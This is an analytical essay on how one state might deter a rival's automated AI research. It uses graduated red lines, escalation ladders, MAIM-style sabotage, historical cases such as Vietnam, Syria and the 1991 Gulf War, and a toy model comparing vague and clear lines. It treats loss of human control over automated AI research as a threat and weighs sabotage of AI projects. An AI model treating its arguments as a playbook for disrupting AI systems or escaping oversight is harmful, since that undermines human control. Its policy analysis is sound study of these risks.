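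The false-alarm rate gives her some support. Suppose A checks B once a month with the 80-and-20 indicator, each month's result is independent, and B has stopped short of line 2. If getting from line 2 to line 3 would take ten months, the probability of at least one false alarm in that time is 89 percent. If it would take two months, the probability is 36 percent. A longer gap therefore gives A more opportunities to respond to a crossing that didn't happen.

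But A can use extra time to check an alarm before acting on it, while it has no way to make up for too little. Kreps also assumes that governments can see published evaluations, the scale of training and other signs of progress, and she argues for development that is both fast and visible. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who writes in the same collection, thinks competition makes developers cut corners. He reports that outside testing of new models before release now takes days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold a model back for many months. If he is right, the race that shortens Kreps's dangerous period would also leave A with fewer evaluations to read.

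## Matching a response to each line

An alarm about state B's research is useful to state A only if A has decided beforehand what to do about it. A's response has to be harsh enough to make B regret crossing the line, but mild enough for B to believe that A would carry it out.

### Kahn's ladder

Strategists who want to order responses from mild to harsh usually start with Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. Kahn sorted its 44 rungs into seven groups and named the thresholds between them (*Managing Crises in the Information Age*, Georgetown Security Studies Review).

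| Group | Rungs | One of its rungs | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Solemn and formal declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Attack on property as an example | Central war |
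| Military central wars | 32–38 | Constrained disarming attack | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | "Spasm" war | None |

The "central sanctuary" is the superpowers' own territory, which neither attacks until one crosses that threshold. Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces a passage that compares the ladder's seven groups of rungs to floors of a department store, each offering options of varying intensity. A rival may not care much which option a state picks within a group, but it will notice a move to another group.

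Unlike B's progress, A's responses have breaks of this kind. A's first act of sabotage, the first it admits to and the first that kills someone each happen on a specific date.

But B may see the breaks in different places. RAND's monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in a conflict that crosses a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants". A can therefore escalate without knowing it, by crossing a threshold that only B considers significant. The US Air Force asked for the monograph after a 2004 war game in which escalation got out of control and surprised even the people running the game.

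Prospect recounts that in 1960 Kahn wrote about escalation as though it would probably be uncontrollable. The superpowers then got through the Cuban missile crisis, which suggested that leaders could manage a confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. Kahn still warned analysts not to treat his escalation ladder as a template for every crisis.

### The case for a mild first response

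Kaufmann's objection to drastic threats can be a reason to threaten a mild response instead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose B would gain 5 units by crossing line 2. B would lose 100 units if A responded drastically, but B sees only a 2 percent chance that A would do so. B therefore expects to lose 2 units and crosses the line. If A instead threatens a response that would make B lose only 10 units, and B thinks it 80 percent likely, B expects to lose 8 units and does not cross.

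The same arithmetic can support Dulles. If B would lose 1,000 units from the drastic response, even a 2 percent chance of it outweighs the gain. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders take even a small chance of nuclear catastrophe seriously. He adds that a nuclear response is almost certain not to happen below some level of provocation, and that nobody knows in advance exactly where that level is.

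A mild response also shows that A is serious. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so Washington might dismiss another one as a bluff. He thinks escalating gradually would be more convincing. It would also leave time to negotiate, and MIRI's David Abecassis likewise values gradual escalation because it gives the rival a chance to back down. A state unsure how well its milder measures work can also try them first and see whether it needs harsher ones.

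Kahn thought Americans tended to do the reverse. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog, quotes him as saying that they are reluctant to begin with moderate force but ready to use "extravagant and uncontrolled force" once committed. The blog also criticises Cold War writing on escalation for relying on rational choice, because decisions may not be very rational after the first nuclear explosion.

### Gradual pressure in Vietnam

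The standard example used to argue against gradual pressure is the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to November 1968. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed hitting 94 targets in a short, heavy campaign. Johnson instead began with targets in the southern part of North Vietnam, moved north in stages, kept the centres of Hanoi and Haiphong off limits for long periods, and paused several times to invite talks.

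Hanoi could read the restraint as a sign that Washington feared a larger war, and it used the time to build dense air defences with Soviet and Chinese help. By the time American aircraft attacked the main oil depots in June 1966, North Vietnam had spread much of its fuel among small tanks and drums around the country, and men and supplies kept moving south.

It is hard to know whether a sudden blow would have worked, though many American officers concluded that it would. The political scientist Robert Pape later argued that bombing failed because the guerrilla war in the South needed few supplies. If he was right, a faster campaign would also have failed. Johnson also had a good reason for caution, since China had entered the Korean War in 1950 when American forces approached its border.

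Russia had a similar experience in Ukraine. Georgetown Security Studies Review judged in 2022 that many of Russia's escalatory steps had failed because they conveyed too little risk or because Russia underestimated how much risk Ukraine would accept.

If B expects pressure on its AI projects, it could stockpile chips, disperse its computing or protect its buildings. Its research also keeps speeding up while A waits for each response to work. Suppose A takes three months to notice that B has crossed line 2, then tries four responses one after another and gives each three months to work. That takes 15 months. If AI's contribution to B's research speed doubles every year, B is working at 7 times its unaided speed by the end. If it doubles every six months, B is working at 17 times its unaided speed and passed line 3 long before. A would therefore have to prepare its harsher responses while the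 milder ones were still running, and be willing to skip some.

### Responses available against an AI programme

| Response | Effect on B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Tells B that A has noticed | Costs A nothing, so proves little |
| Demand for inspection | Gives B a way to clear itself | B may refuse in order to protect secrets |
| Export controls | Slow the growth of B's computing power | B keeps the chips it already has |
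| Sanctions | Impose costs outside AI | Hurt A's own companies and take time |
| Matching effort | Reduces the lead B could gain | Speeds up the race |
| Covert disruption | Delays the project | B may not know who did it or why |
| Open attack | Destroys equipment and shows resolve | Could start a war |

The order is approximate. Kahn put a "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade at rung 20, eight rungs above a large conventional war. A ban on selling one type of chip is far milder than a full embargo, so A has to decide the scale of a response as well as its type.

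States may also have used some of these responses already. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, well before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed their deterrence scheme. A state in that position can tighten its controls, but its rival has already adapted to part of the penalty. The United States had the same difficulty in 2019 with Iran, which was already under heavy US sanctions.

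Mueller observes that carrying out a threat is sometimes in a state's own interest, so the state isn't tempted to back out. Matching B's effort is the clearest example. B would readily believe that A will speed up its own AI research if B does. But A would then cross the lines it had drawn for B, and B could claim the right to respond.

### Whether sabotage can stop a project

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it, relies mainly on sabotage. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do much to stop a rival's project. Developers can restore a saved version of a model, and a large state's computing equipment is spread across many sites and owners. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and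 Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but didn't stop them. He acknowledges that the sample is limited.

The historical precedents suggest much the same. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sabotage of the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, and North Korea has nuclear weapons. Germany never built a bomb, but sabotage was at most one of several reasons.

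A delay can still be useful. If B's speed-up doubles every six months, B would take ten months to get from line 2 to line 3. Sabotage that cut its rate of progress by a quarter would extend that to 14 months, and A might use the extra time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja want only a delay from MAIM, which they hope will hold off destabilising projects for some years until states have a more verifiable arrangement. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

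But a threat of delay may not dissuade a state that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds. Abecassis thinks A would then have to threaten broader punishment, including attacks on targets outside AI, and he considers that less stable than denial.

### What B loses by stopping

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state. Halting its AI programme would lose it about as much as an attack would, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

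A simple inequality shows when this objection holds. Let *V* be the value B places on success, *p* the chance that A's sabotage stops the project for good, *K* what B spends on protecting it, *C* the further punishment B expects, and *R* what B keeps or gains by complying. B complies when

*R* > (1 − *p*)*V* − *K* − *C*.

Suppose A threatens only sabotage, demands that B give up everything and offers nothing in return, so that *R*, *K* and *C* are all zero. B then gains by continuing if sabotage might fail, and loses nothing by continuing even if sabotage is certain to succeed. Rehman and colleagues make this objection, and it is correct for an all-or-nothing demand.

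Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that carries on. Escalating interventions would warn the rival and make it spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it still refused to negotiate, others would learn that it is belligerent. The threats would also target the most dangerous methods, especially fully automated research, pushing the rival toward safer ones.

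The last part of their reply is the best answer to the objection, because a state that gives up one method keeps the rest of its programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is 100 and sabotage has a 20 percent chance of stopping B for good. Carrying on is then worth 80 to B, minus 10 for protection and 15 for punishment, which leaves 55. B would refuse a demand to abandon AI altogether, but it would comply with a demand to stay below line 2 if slower research is worth 60 to it. Graduated lines therefore have an advantage here over a demand to stop everything, provided B believes A won't follow the small demand with a larger one.

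### Retaliation and attribution

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can see an attack coming, knows who launched it and can almost certainly retaliate with devastating effect. They doubt that any of this holds for AI. A rival may hide its project, advanced AI may make an attack hard to trace, and a state can't be sure that its means of responding will survive or that sabotage will work.

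They also think the threatened state could deter the sabotage. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China wanted to disrupt an American AI project, its leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation, when it works by preemption. A state disrupts a project because it sees an imminent threat, so its ability to strike back after an attack doesn't matter. No one has to identify the saboteur either, since a developer who expects disruption has less reason to start, whoever causes it.

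This is a good defence of sabotage as denial, but attribution matters for a ladder of responses. If equipment at B's research site fails for no apparent reason, B may blame a faulty supplier and not learn that it crossed line 2 or that something worse awaits at line 3. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves want a rival to learn from early escalations that it has crossed a line. To send that message, A would have to claim responsibility, at least privately, and would lose some of the protection from retaliation that secrecy gave it.

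Their reply also doesn't remove the danger that B will retaliate after A's first move. But A may not fear retaliation in kind. Mueller notes that a state losing the race could accept damage to both sides' AI projects, as a chess player gladly gives up a rook for a queen. To deter A in that case, B would have to threaten something beyond A's AI sector, which raises the stakes for both.

Hendrycks and Khoja justify the first move as self-defence. Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say the description better fits a state seeking total dominance. They expect views of what is legitimate to change as officials understand the danger. That may be true of a project close to superintelligence, but it is much less convincing at line 2, where B could say that its programmers merely have good tools. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points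 out a related weakness: MAIM can slow the main parties down without escalation only if they already believe in it.

### Estimates of whether states would act

Delaney puts numbers on the argument for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives 60 percent to China acting strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives 60 percent to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. The product is

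0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These figures are one analyst's judgements, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. Raising each by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

The same figures imply a 42 percent chance that China begins sabotage, and about a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States does not back down. That is two such cases for every three in which the threat works. Some of them might end in a hidden race rather than a war, but the ratio is poor for a policy meant to prevent conflict.

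Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider a preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI reports from a later version of their study that a state's temptation to attack depends on the shift in power it expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

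These conditions are most likely to arise late, around lines 3 and 4. At line 1 the expected shift in power is small, so a threat of attack would be hard to believe. Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival's. So if A is ahead, B has some reason to suspect that A's lines are meant to keep B behind.

Low-level sabotage may be much more likely than war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds the accumulating risk of misuse or loss of control, which threatens both.

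### How nuclear weapons affect the stakes

All these threats depend on what the loser of an AI race would suffer. The political scientist James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, argues that AI is unlikely to make any state invulnerable to nuclear attack. To disarm a well-prepared rival, a state would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. A perfect missile defence faces similar obstacles, and the rival could add decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

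North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more. A state with an economy transformed by AI still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

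If Fearon is right, B has less to gain from winning the race and is easier to deter. In the earlier example, reducing *V* from 100 to 40 cuts the value of carrying on from 55 to 7, so a small inducement might be enough to make B stop. But A also has less to fear, so B has more reason to doubt that A would risk a war to stop B. Fearon's argument therefore strengthens the case for mild responses and weakens the case for drastic ones.

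It has two limits. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as independent agents, and a loss of control would endanger A whatever happened to the nuclear balance. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects a rival to neutralise its nuclear weapons may attack anyway.

### Responses for state A's four lines

A also has to match its response to the strength of its evidence. A response is worth making when

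chance that B crossed × benefit of responding > chance that B complied × harm of punishing it wrongly.

With the indicator from the running example, the odds that B has crossed line 2 are 4 to 9 after one alarm, 16 to 9 after two independent alarms, and 64 to 9 after three. A should therefore respond only if the ratio of the harm from a wrongful response to the benefit of a correct one is below 0.44 after one alarm, 1.8 after two, or 7.1 after three. A request for inspection easily meets the one-alarm limit. An open attack might not meet even the three-alarm limit, because A would still have about one chance in eight of attacking a state that had complied.

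How quickly a response takes effect matters as much as how severe it is. If sanctions take two months to have an effect, B can use that time at line 2 to make progress that would take six months without AI help, and at line 3 to make 20 months' worth. A should therefore use its slow measures early, even though a strictly proportionate ladder might save sanctions for a more serious violation.

The following set of responses is one way for A to meet these requirements.

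| Line | Evidence A requires | Response | B can end it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 1.5 times as fast | One alarm | Closer monitoring, with no public response | Nothing to end |
| 2: 3 times | One alarm | Private protest and a request for inspection | Explaining the alarm or admitting inspectors |
| 2, if B refuses | Two independent alarms | Export controls, then limited sanctions | Returning below the line and letting A check |
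| 3: 10 times | Three alarms, or two and a refused inspection | Disruption of the research project, which A privately admits to | Halting automated research at that site |
| 4: no human directs | Direct evidence, such as B's own records | Open disruption, with armed attack only if a loss of control seems near | Restoring human approval and letting A check |

A's response at line 4 should depend on how fast B's research is by then. If B removed its human directors when research was running at twice the unaided speed, A could begin with inspection and export controls, because it would still have time to see whether they worked. If research was running at ten times the unaided speed, A should use the response in the last row.

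Armed attack remains the weakest threat in the table because A would have to risk war on disputed evidence, and the attack might only delay B. A should probably not promise it outright, since backing down at line 4 would make B doubt the milder responses as well. The list leaves out a matching effort by A because A can't credibly demand restraint while racing toward the same lines.

### What A must promise if B stops

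A's basic promise is to end each response once B meets the condition in the last column, and not to attack B while B stays below the line. Iran had no such promise when it stopped at 60 percent enrichment. A should also say that B may keep its ordinary AI services and slower research, because B's reason to comply depends on what it gets to keep.

A would probably have to accept the same limits. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He also thinks a China worried enough to use sabotage would probably be willing to limit its own AI development in return for an American slowdown. Accepting limits would reassure B more than a promise to use advanced AI kindly because, as Delaney notes, a state with a decisive advantage would no longer face the international pressure that normally makes states keep their promises. One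 remedy he suggests is a rule in an AI system that forbids it from helping to overthrow foreign governments, though Washington may not want to accept such a strict constraint.

Mueller warns that reassurance works slowly, because foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and trust actions over words. One risky way he mentions for a state to show good faith is to leave its own AI facilities open to attack. He also cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. If B expected compliance to leave it permanently behind, A's threats alone might not deter it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

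A also needs to promise in advance that a clean inspection will close the matter and that it won't use anything the inspectors see to choose targets. If A requested inspections after a single alarm, most requests would go to a B that had not crossed line 2, and B is more likely to admit inspectors if A has made these promises.

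## How precisely to announce a line

Once state A has chosen its lines and prepared its responses, it has to decide how much of this to tell state B. It could publish the exact speeds and the penalty for passing each one. Or it could say only that it won't tolerate "dangerous automation of AI research" and let B guess the rest. Strategists have defended both policies, and they disagree partly because they use the word "ambiguity" for several different things.

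### Vague lines, uncertain responses and unknown dangers

A vague line leaves B unsure which conduct A forbids. If A forbids "dangerous automation", for example, B can't tell whether that covers research at twice the unaided speed or only research that no human directs.

When the response is uncertain, B knows where the line is but not what A will do if B crosses it. The best-known example is American policy on Taiwan, usually called strategic ambiguity. An invasion would be easy to recognise, but Washington has long avoided a firm promise to fight one. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* describes a debate over whether the United States should make that promise publicly and in advance.

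Governments do not choose the point at which danger begins, and they may not know where it is. Polar ice sheets, for example, may collapse once carbon dioxide in the air passes some level between 350 and 550 parts per million, but nobody knows the exact level. Similarly, nobody knows how fast automated AI research can run before its developers lose control of it. A could draw a clear line at 3 times the unaided speed without knowing whether the danger begins at 2 times or 20.

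A line can also be vague on purpose or because its drafter has no choice. One way to tell is to imagine giving A's officials every fact about B's research and asking them whether B has crossed the line. If they agree, A has an exact line in mind and is keeping it to itself. If they still argue, the vagueness is in the concept. "Three times as fast" has some of this vagueness even after A names a baseline, because B's unaided speed is hypothetical. Altman and Miller's test of precision counts both sorts as a weakness, but A can remove only the deliberate sort, for example by telling B privately what it means. (Errors in detection are a separate problem, since B can secretly cross an exact line.)

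### The case for leaving room for doubt

When a line is clear, a rival knows how far it can safely go. Iran kept its uranium just below the amount Netanyahu had marked on his chart and went on installing centrifuges. If A announces a limit of 3, B can plan to run its research at 2.9, but B has a reason to stop sooner if it thinks A might act anywhere from 2 to 4.

A clear promise can also force a government into something it would rather not do. Scott Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, called this the commitment trap. He observed that a rival can judge most of what makes a threat believable before anyone makes it: the interests at stake, the likely damage from counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation and the legitimacy of the response. A new threat changes none of these and only makes failing to act worse for the leader. It therefore deters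 by making the leader more likely to carry it out, even when that would be a mistake. If a threat makes A 40 percent likely to attack after a violation, up from 10 percent, B has more reason to comply, but A is also four times as likely to start a war if B crosses the line anyway.

Sagan made this argument against a deliberately vague policy. The United States refused to say how it would answer a chemical or biological attack, so that rivals would have to consider a nuclear reply. He thought such hints could trap a president too, and he wanted Washington to threaten conventional retaliation plainly instead. His main example is John F. Kennedy, who warned in September 1962 that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, but didn't say what he would do. When American intelligence found the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers that he should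 have said a month earlier "that we don't care". Because he had said the opposite, he believed that doing nothing would increase the danger.

Barack Obama's warning to Syria was vaguer still. On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked whether he might use the military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. According to ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013), he replied that the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this "would change my calculus". He didn't specify what quantity would cross the line or what he would do in response. The next day, the Associated Press described the line as the point at which his administration "could feel forced to intervene militarily" (Klapper (2012), in *Obama calls WMD his 'red line' in Syria*). Within a year, ABC News notes, journalists had simplified it to a rule against using chemical weapons on Syria's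 own people.

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared air strikes and asked Congress to approve them. While Congress considered the request, he defended the red line, saying he "didn't pluck it out of thin air" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Obama's blurry red line*). He then accepted a Russian plan under which Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons. One can argue that he kept to his original words, since his calculus did change. But many critics judged him by the simplified version and concluded that he had backed down. A leader who speaks vaguely to keep his options open can't control how precisely others remember his words.

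Hendrycks and Khoja reject the claim that MAIM needs exact lines announced beforehand, and they defend ambiguity with two comparisons. First, the United States has hinted that it might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. It has not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Second, law uses deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable", which still constrain people. Tax law makes little use of such terms, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider it particularly fragile, presumably because people can see how to get around an exact rule.

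The legal comparison leaves out the courts. A driver unsure what "reasonable care" means can ask a lawyer, who can draw on a century of judgments, and each new judgment makes the term a little clearer. If the driver guesses wrong, a neutral judge decides what he owes. A and B have no such judge and no past cases about automated research, so B would learn what A considers unreasonable only when A disabled B's equipment.

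Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer. They want states to keep discussing how they would respond to specific developments, and they expect early, mild escalations to show where a line lies if talking fails. They also accept that a threat to sabotage anything called "AGI" would be too vague to usefully shape a rival's expectations. Their position is therefore closer to starting vague and clarifying over time than to permanent ambiguity.

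### Whether the absence of an attack proves anything

The intact power grid is weak evidence that ambiguous threats work, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it. They may have feared a conventional military response, found the attack too difficult, or wanted to save their access for a war. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute, describes the general problem that people who study whether deterrence works lack data for key claims and have little insight into cause and effect.

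A decade without an attack is strong evidence that a threat works only if someone badly wanted to attack, and analysts usually don't know whether anyone did. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a threat is effective, and that an effective threat prevents every attack. If rivals would otherwise attack with a probability of 10 percent a year, a decade would pass without an attack 35 percent of the time even if the threat were useless. Such a decade would therefore raise the analyst's estimate that the threat works from 50 to 74 percent. If the probability of attack were only 1 percent a year, the same decade would raise the estimate to about 53 percent.

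The 1991 Gulf War looks like a better test, because Iraq had chemical weapons and was losing. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil installations or sponsored terrorism against the coalition. Iraq did not use the weapons. Iraqi officials later said fear of nuclear retaliation had stopped them, and many American officials believed it.

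Sagan doubts that the nuclear hints deserve the credit. Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwaiti oil wells and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks, so the same letter failed to prevent two of the three things it prohibited. Washington had also threatened to overthrow the regime, which may have worried Saddam more. And Iraqi officials had a reason to emphasise the nuclear threat, since it made their government look like a victim. Bush had privately decided against using nuclear weapons, and American leaders later revealed this in their memoirs. A future president threatening nuclear retaliation might therefore have to speak more plainly to be believed. Ambiguous threats may work less well once rivals learn that an earlier one was a bluff.

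Delaney gives an example of a rival that clearly does want to push further. No NATO country has said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do in its airspace to be shot down, and he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if incursions were certain to go unpunished. That is probably true, but it compares a vague threat with no threat, so it doesn't show that a vague threat works better than a clear one. Russia has also continued to enter NATO airspace.

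### The case for clarity

Schelling's work on salience suggests that a vague line is hard to keep because rivals can't both recognise a limit that one of them is hiding. If A privately intends to act at capability level 3 but B thinks the limit is level 5, A will take B's reaching level 3 as deliberate defiance, even though B sees nothing unusual in it.

People have also blamed several wars on vague commitments. Benson's *Constructing International Security* cites July 1914 as perhaps the most famous case. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral nor give France and Russia a firm guarantee, so Germany could hope that Britain would stay out. But HCSS's *Deterrence Warning Messages* (2025) notes that people often blame poor communication when deterrence fails. Such explanations are easy to produce afterwards, and nobody can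 test whether a clearer British warning would have prevented war in 1914.

Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* argues that ambiguity over Taiwan suited a time when China was weak and aligned with the United States against the Soviet Union, but now encourages miscalculation by hiding American resolve. The evidence is disputed. In War on the Rocks, Alastair Iain Johnston and colleagues described two survey experiments, from 2019 and 2020, on how a clearer American commitment would affect Taiwanese people's willingness to fight and their support for independence. They essentially endorsed the existing ambiguity, but a reply in the same publication argued that their results favoured clarity.

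Political scientists call the domestic penalty for dropping a threat an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. A leader who doesn't mean to fight therefore has a reason to back down early. If a leader doesn't back down despite the growing penalty, the rival learns that the threat is probably serious. A vague threat is less informative because the leader faces a smaller penalty for abandoning it.

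*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) calls this "tying hands" and distinguishes it from "sinking costs", which means spending money in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. A could sink costs by paying for alternative chip suppliers before it threatens B with sanctions. That would show B that A is serious without publicly committing A to any particular act.

### Experiments on vague and specific threats

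Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, tested whether a president's choice of words affects the audience cost. They gave 10,400 Americans versions of a short story in which a foreign government masses troops on the border of a smaller neighbour and then invades, and the United States sends no forces. Approval of how the president handled the crisis was 40 percent when he had said from the start that the country would stay out, 25 percent when he had said that the United States "will not tolerate" the invasion, and 16 percent when he had said that the US military would protect the smaller country.

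A second experiment, with 2,500 people, added stories in which the president fights. After a specific threat, 24 percent approved of the president if he backed down, 40 percent if he fought for a year and lost 4,000 troops without driving the invader out, and 55 percent if he won. A president who cared only about approval would therefore rather fight an unsuccessful war than back down from a specific threat. That incentive should make clear threats more credible, but it also creates Sagan's trap by pushing the president to carry them out.

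A later survey experiment tested the trap directly on 1,001 American adults. Each read a scenario in which North Korea was preparing a chemical attack and the president responded with no threat, a vague threat of an "overwhelming and devastating" reply, or an explicit nuclear threat. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. If the president answered with conventional weapons, the explicit threat measurably reduced his approval, but the vague one did not. Using nuclear weapons after the vague threat was less popular than not using them.

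A vague threat lost the president 15 points in the first study and none in the second, probably because he did nothing after the invasion in the first study but ordered a military response in the second. The American public may punish a leader more for inaction than for acting more mildly than he hinted. That would suit a state with a ladder of responses, which can promise to respond and then choose a mild option. But leaders may feel trapped even when the public would forgive them, and a threat that A can soften without penalty is also easier for B to discount.

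Statistical work supports part of Fearon's theory. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates that countries with higher audience costs stand firmer once a dispute begins and that their opponents back down more. These countries also start more disputes, because they can exploit the advantage. But crises since 1945 include few clear cases of audience costs at work, partly because leaders avoid threats they can't back out of.

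Both survey experiments varied the response but kept the line clear, since an invasion or a chemical attack is easy to recognise. They provide little evidence about what happens when the line itself is vague.

### A model of a vague line

A simple model can separate the effects. Suppose B chooses how far to go towards a forbidden goal, from 0 (no progress) to 1 (all the way), and gains an amount equal to the distance. If B crosses A's line, it loses *D*, which already accounts for B's doubts about whether A would respond.

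If B knows the line is at 0.5, it can sensibly either stop there and gain 0.5 or go all the way and gain 1 − *D*. The line holds if *D* is more than 0.5.

Now suppose A keeps the position secret and B thinks it equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. If B goes to a point *x* in that range, the chance that it has crossed the line is (*x* − 0.3)/0.4, and its expected gain is

*x* − *D*(*x* − 0.3)/0.4.

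The table compares B's options for a moderate and a strong threat.

| B goes to | Known line, *D* = 0.6 | Vague line, *D* = 0.6 | Known line, *D* = 0.8 | Vague line, *D* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.3** |
| 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.2 | **0.5** | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At *D* = 0.6, the known line stops B halfway, but the vague line doesn't stop B at all. B can be sure of avoiding the penalty only by stopping at 0.3, and it gains more by going all the way and accepting the penalty. At *D* = 0.8, both lines stop B, and the vague one stops it earlier.

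More generally, if the line is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance *w* of 0.5, B stops at 0.5 − *w* when

*D* > 0.5 + *w*,

and otherwise goes all the way. Each extra 0.1 of vagueness on either side makes B stop 0.1 sooner, but only if the penalty is 0.1 larger. Vagueness therefore helps a strong threat and can break a moderate one.

A usually won't know how B values the penalty. If *D* is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 1.0, the known line holds five times in six, and B goes 0.58 of the way on average. The vague line holds half the time, and B goes 0.65 of the way on average. If *D* instead lies between 0.6 and 1.2, B goes 0.5 of the way on average with the known line and 0.42 with the vague one, so the vague line is the better choice.

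The moderate threat fails because B faces the same penalty at 0.7 as at 1, so once it expects the penalty, it has no reason to stop. A second line can fix this. Suppose A keeps the vague line with *D* = 0.6 and adds a clear line at 0.8, with a further penalty of 0.2 for crossing it. B then gets only 0.2 whether it stops at 0.8 or goes all the way to 1, so it does best by stopping at 0.3. In this example, a modest second penalty makes the vague first line effective, which is a good argument for having more than one line.

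For simplicity, the model assumes that A sees every crossing and always responds, that responding has no downside for A, and that B moves only once, so B can't advance a little at a time to find out where the line is. It also assumes that B controls exactly how far it goes, but a laboratory can overshoot when an AI model turns out more capable than expected. That risk gives B a reason to leave a margin below even a clear line.

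The model also assumes that B can assign a definite probability to each position of the line. Real governments would have to guess these probabilities, and their guesses may be self-serving. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) summarises experiments in which people shared a resource of uncertain size. The greater the uncertainty, the more they overestimated the resource and the more they took. If B treats a vague line the same way, it will assume A's limit is towards the far end of the range, and vagueness will restrain it less than the model predicts.

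### Experiments with a hidden catastrophe

The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied unknown danger points with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played a game for real money in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum from their earnings. Before contributing, the students proposed a target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

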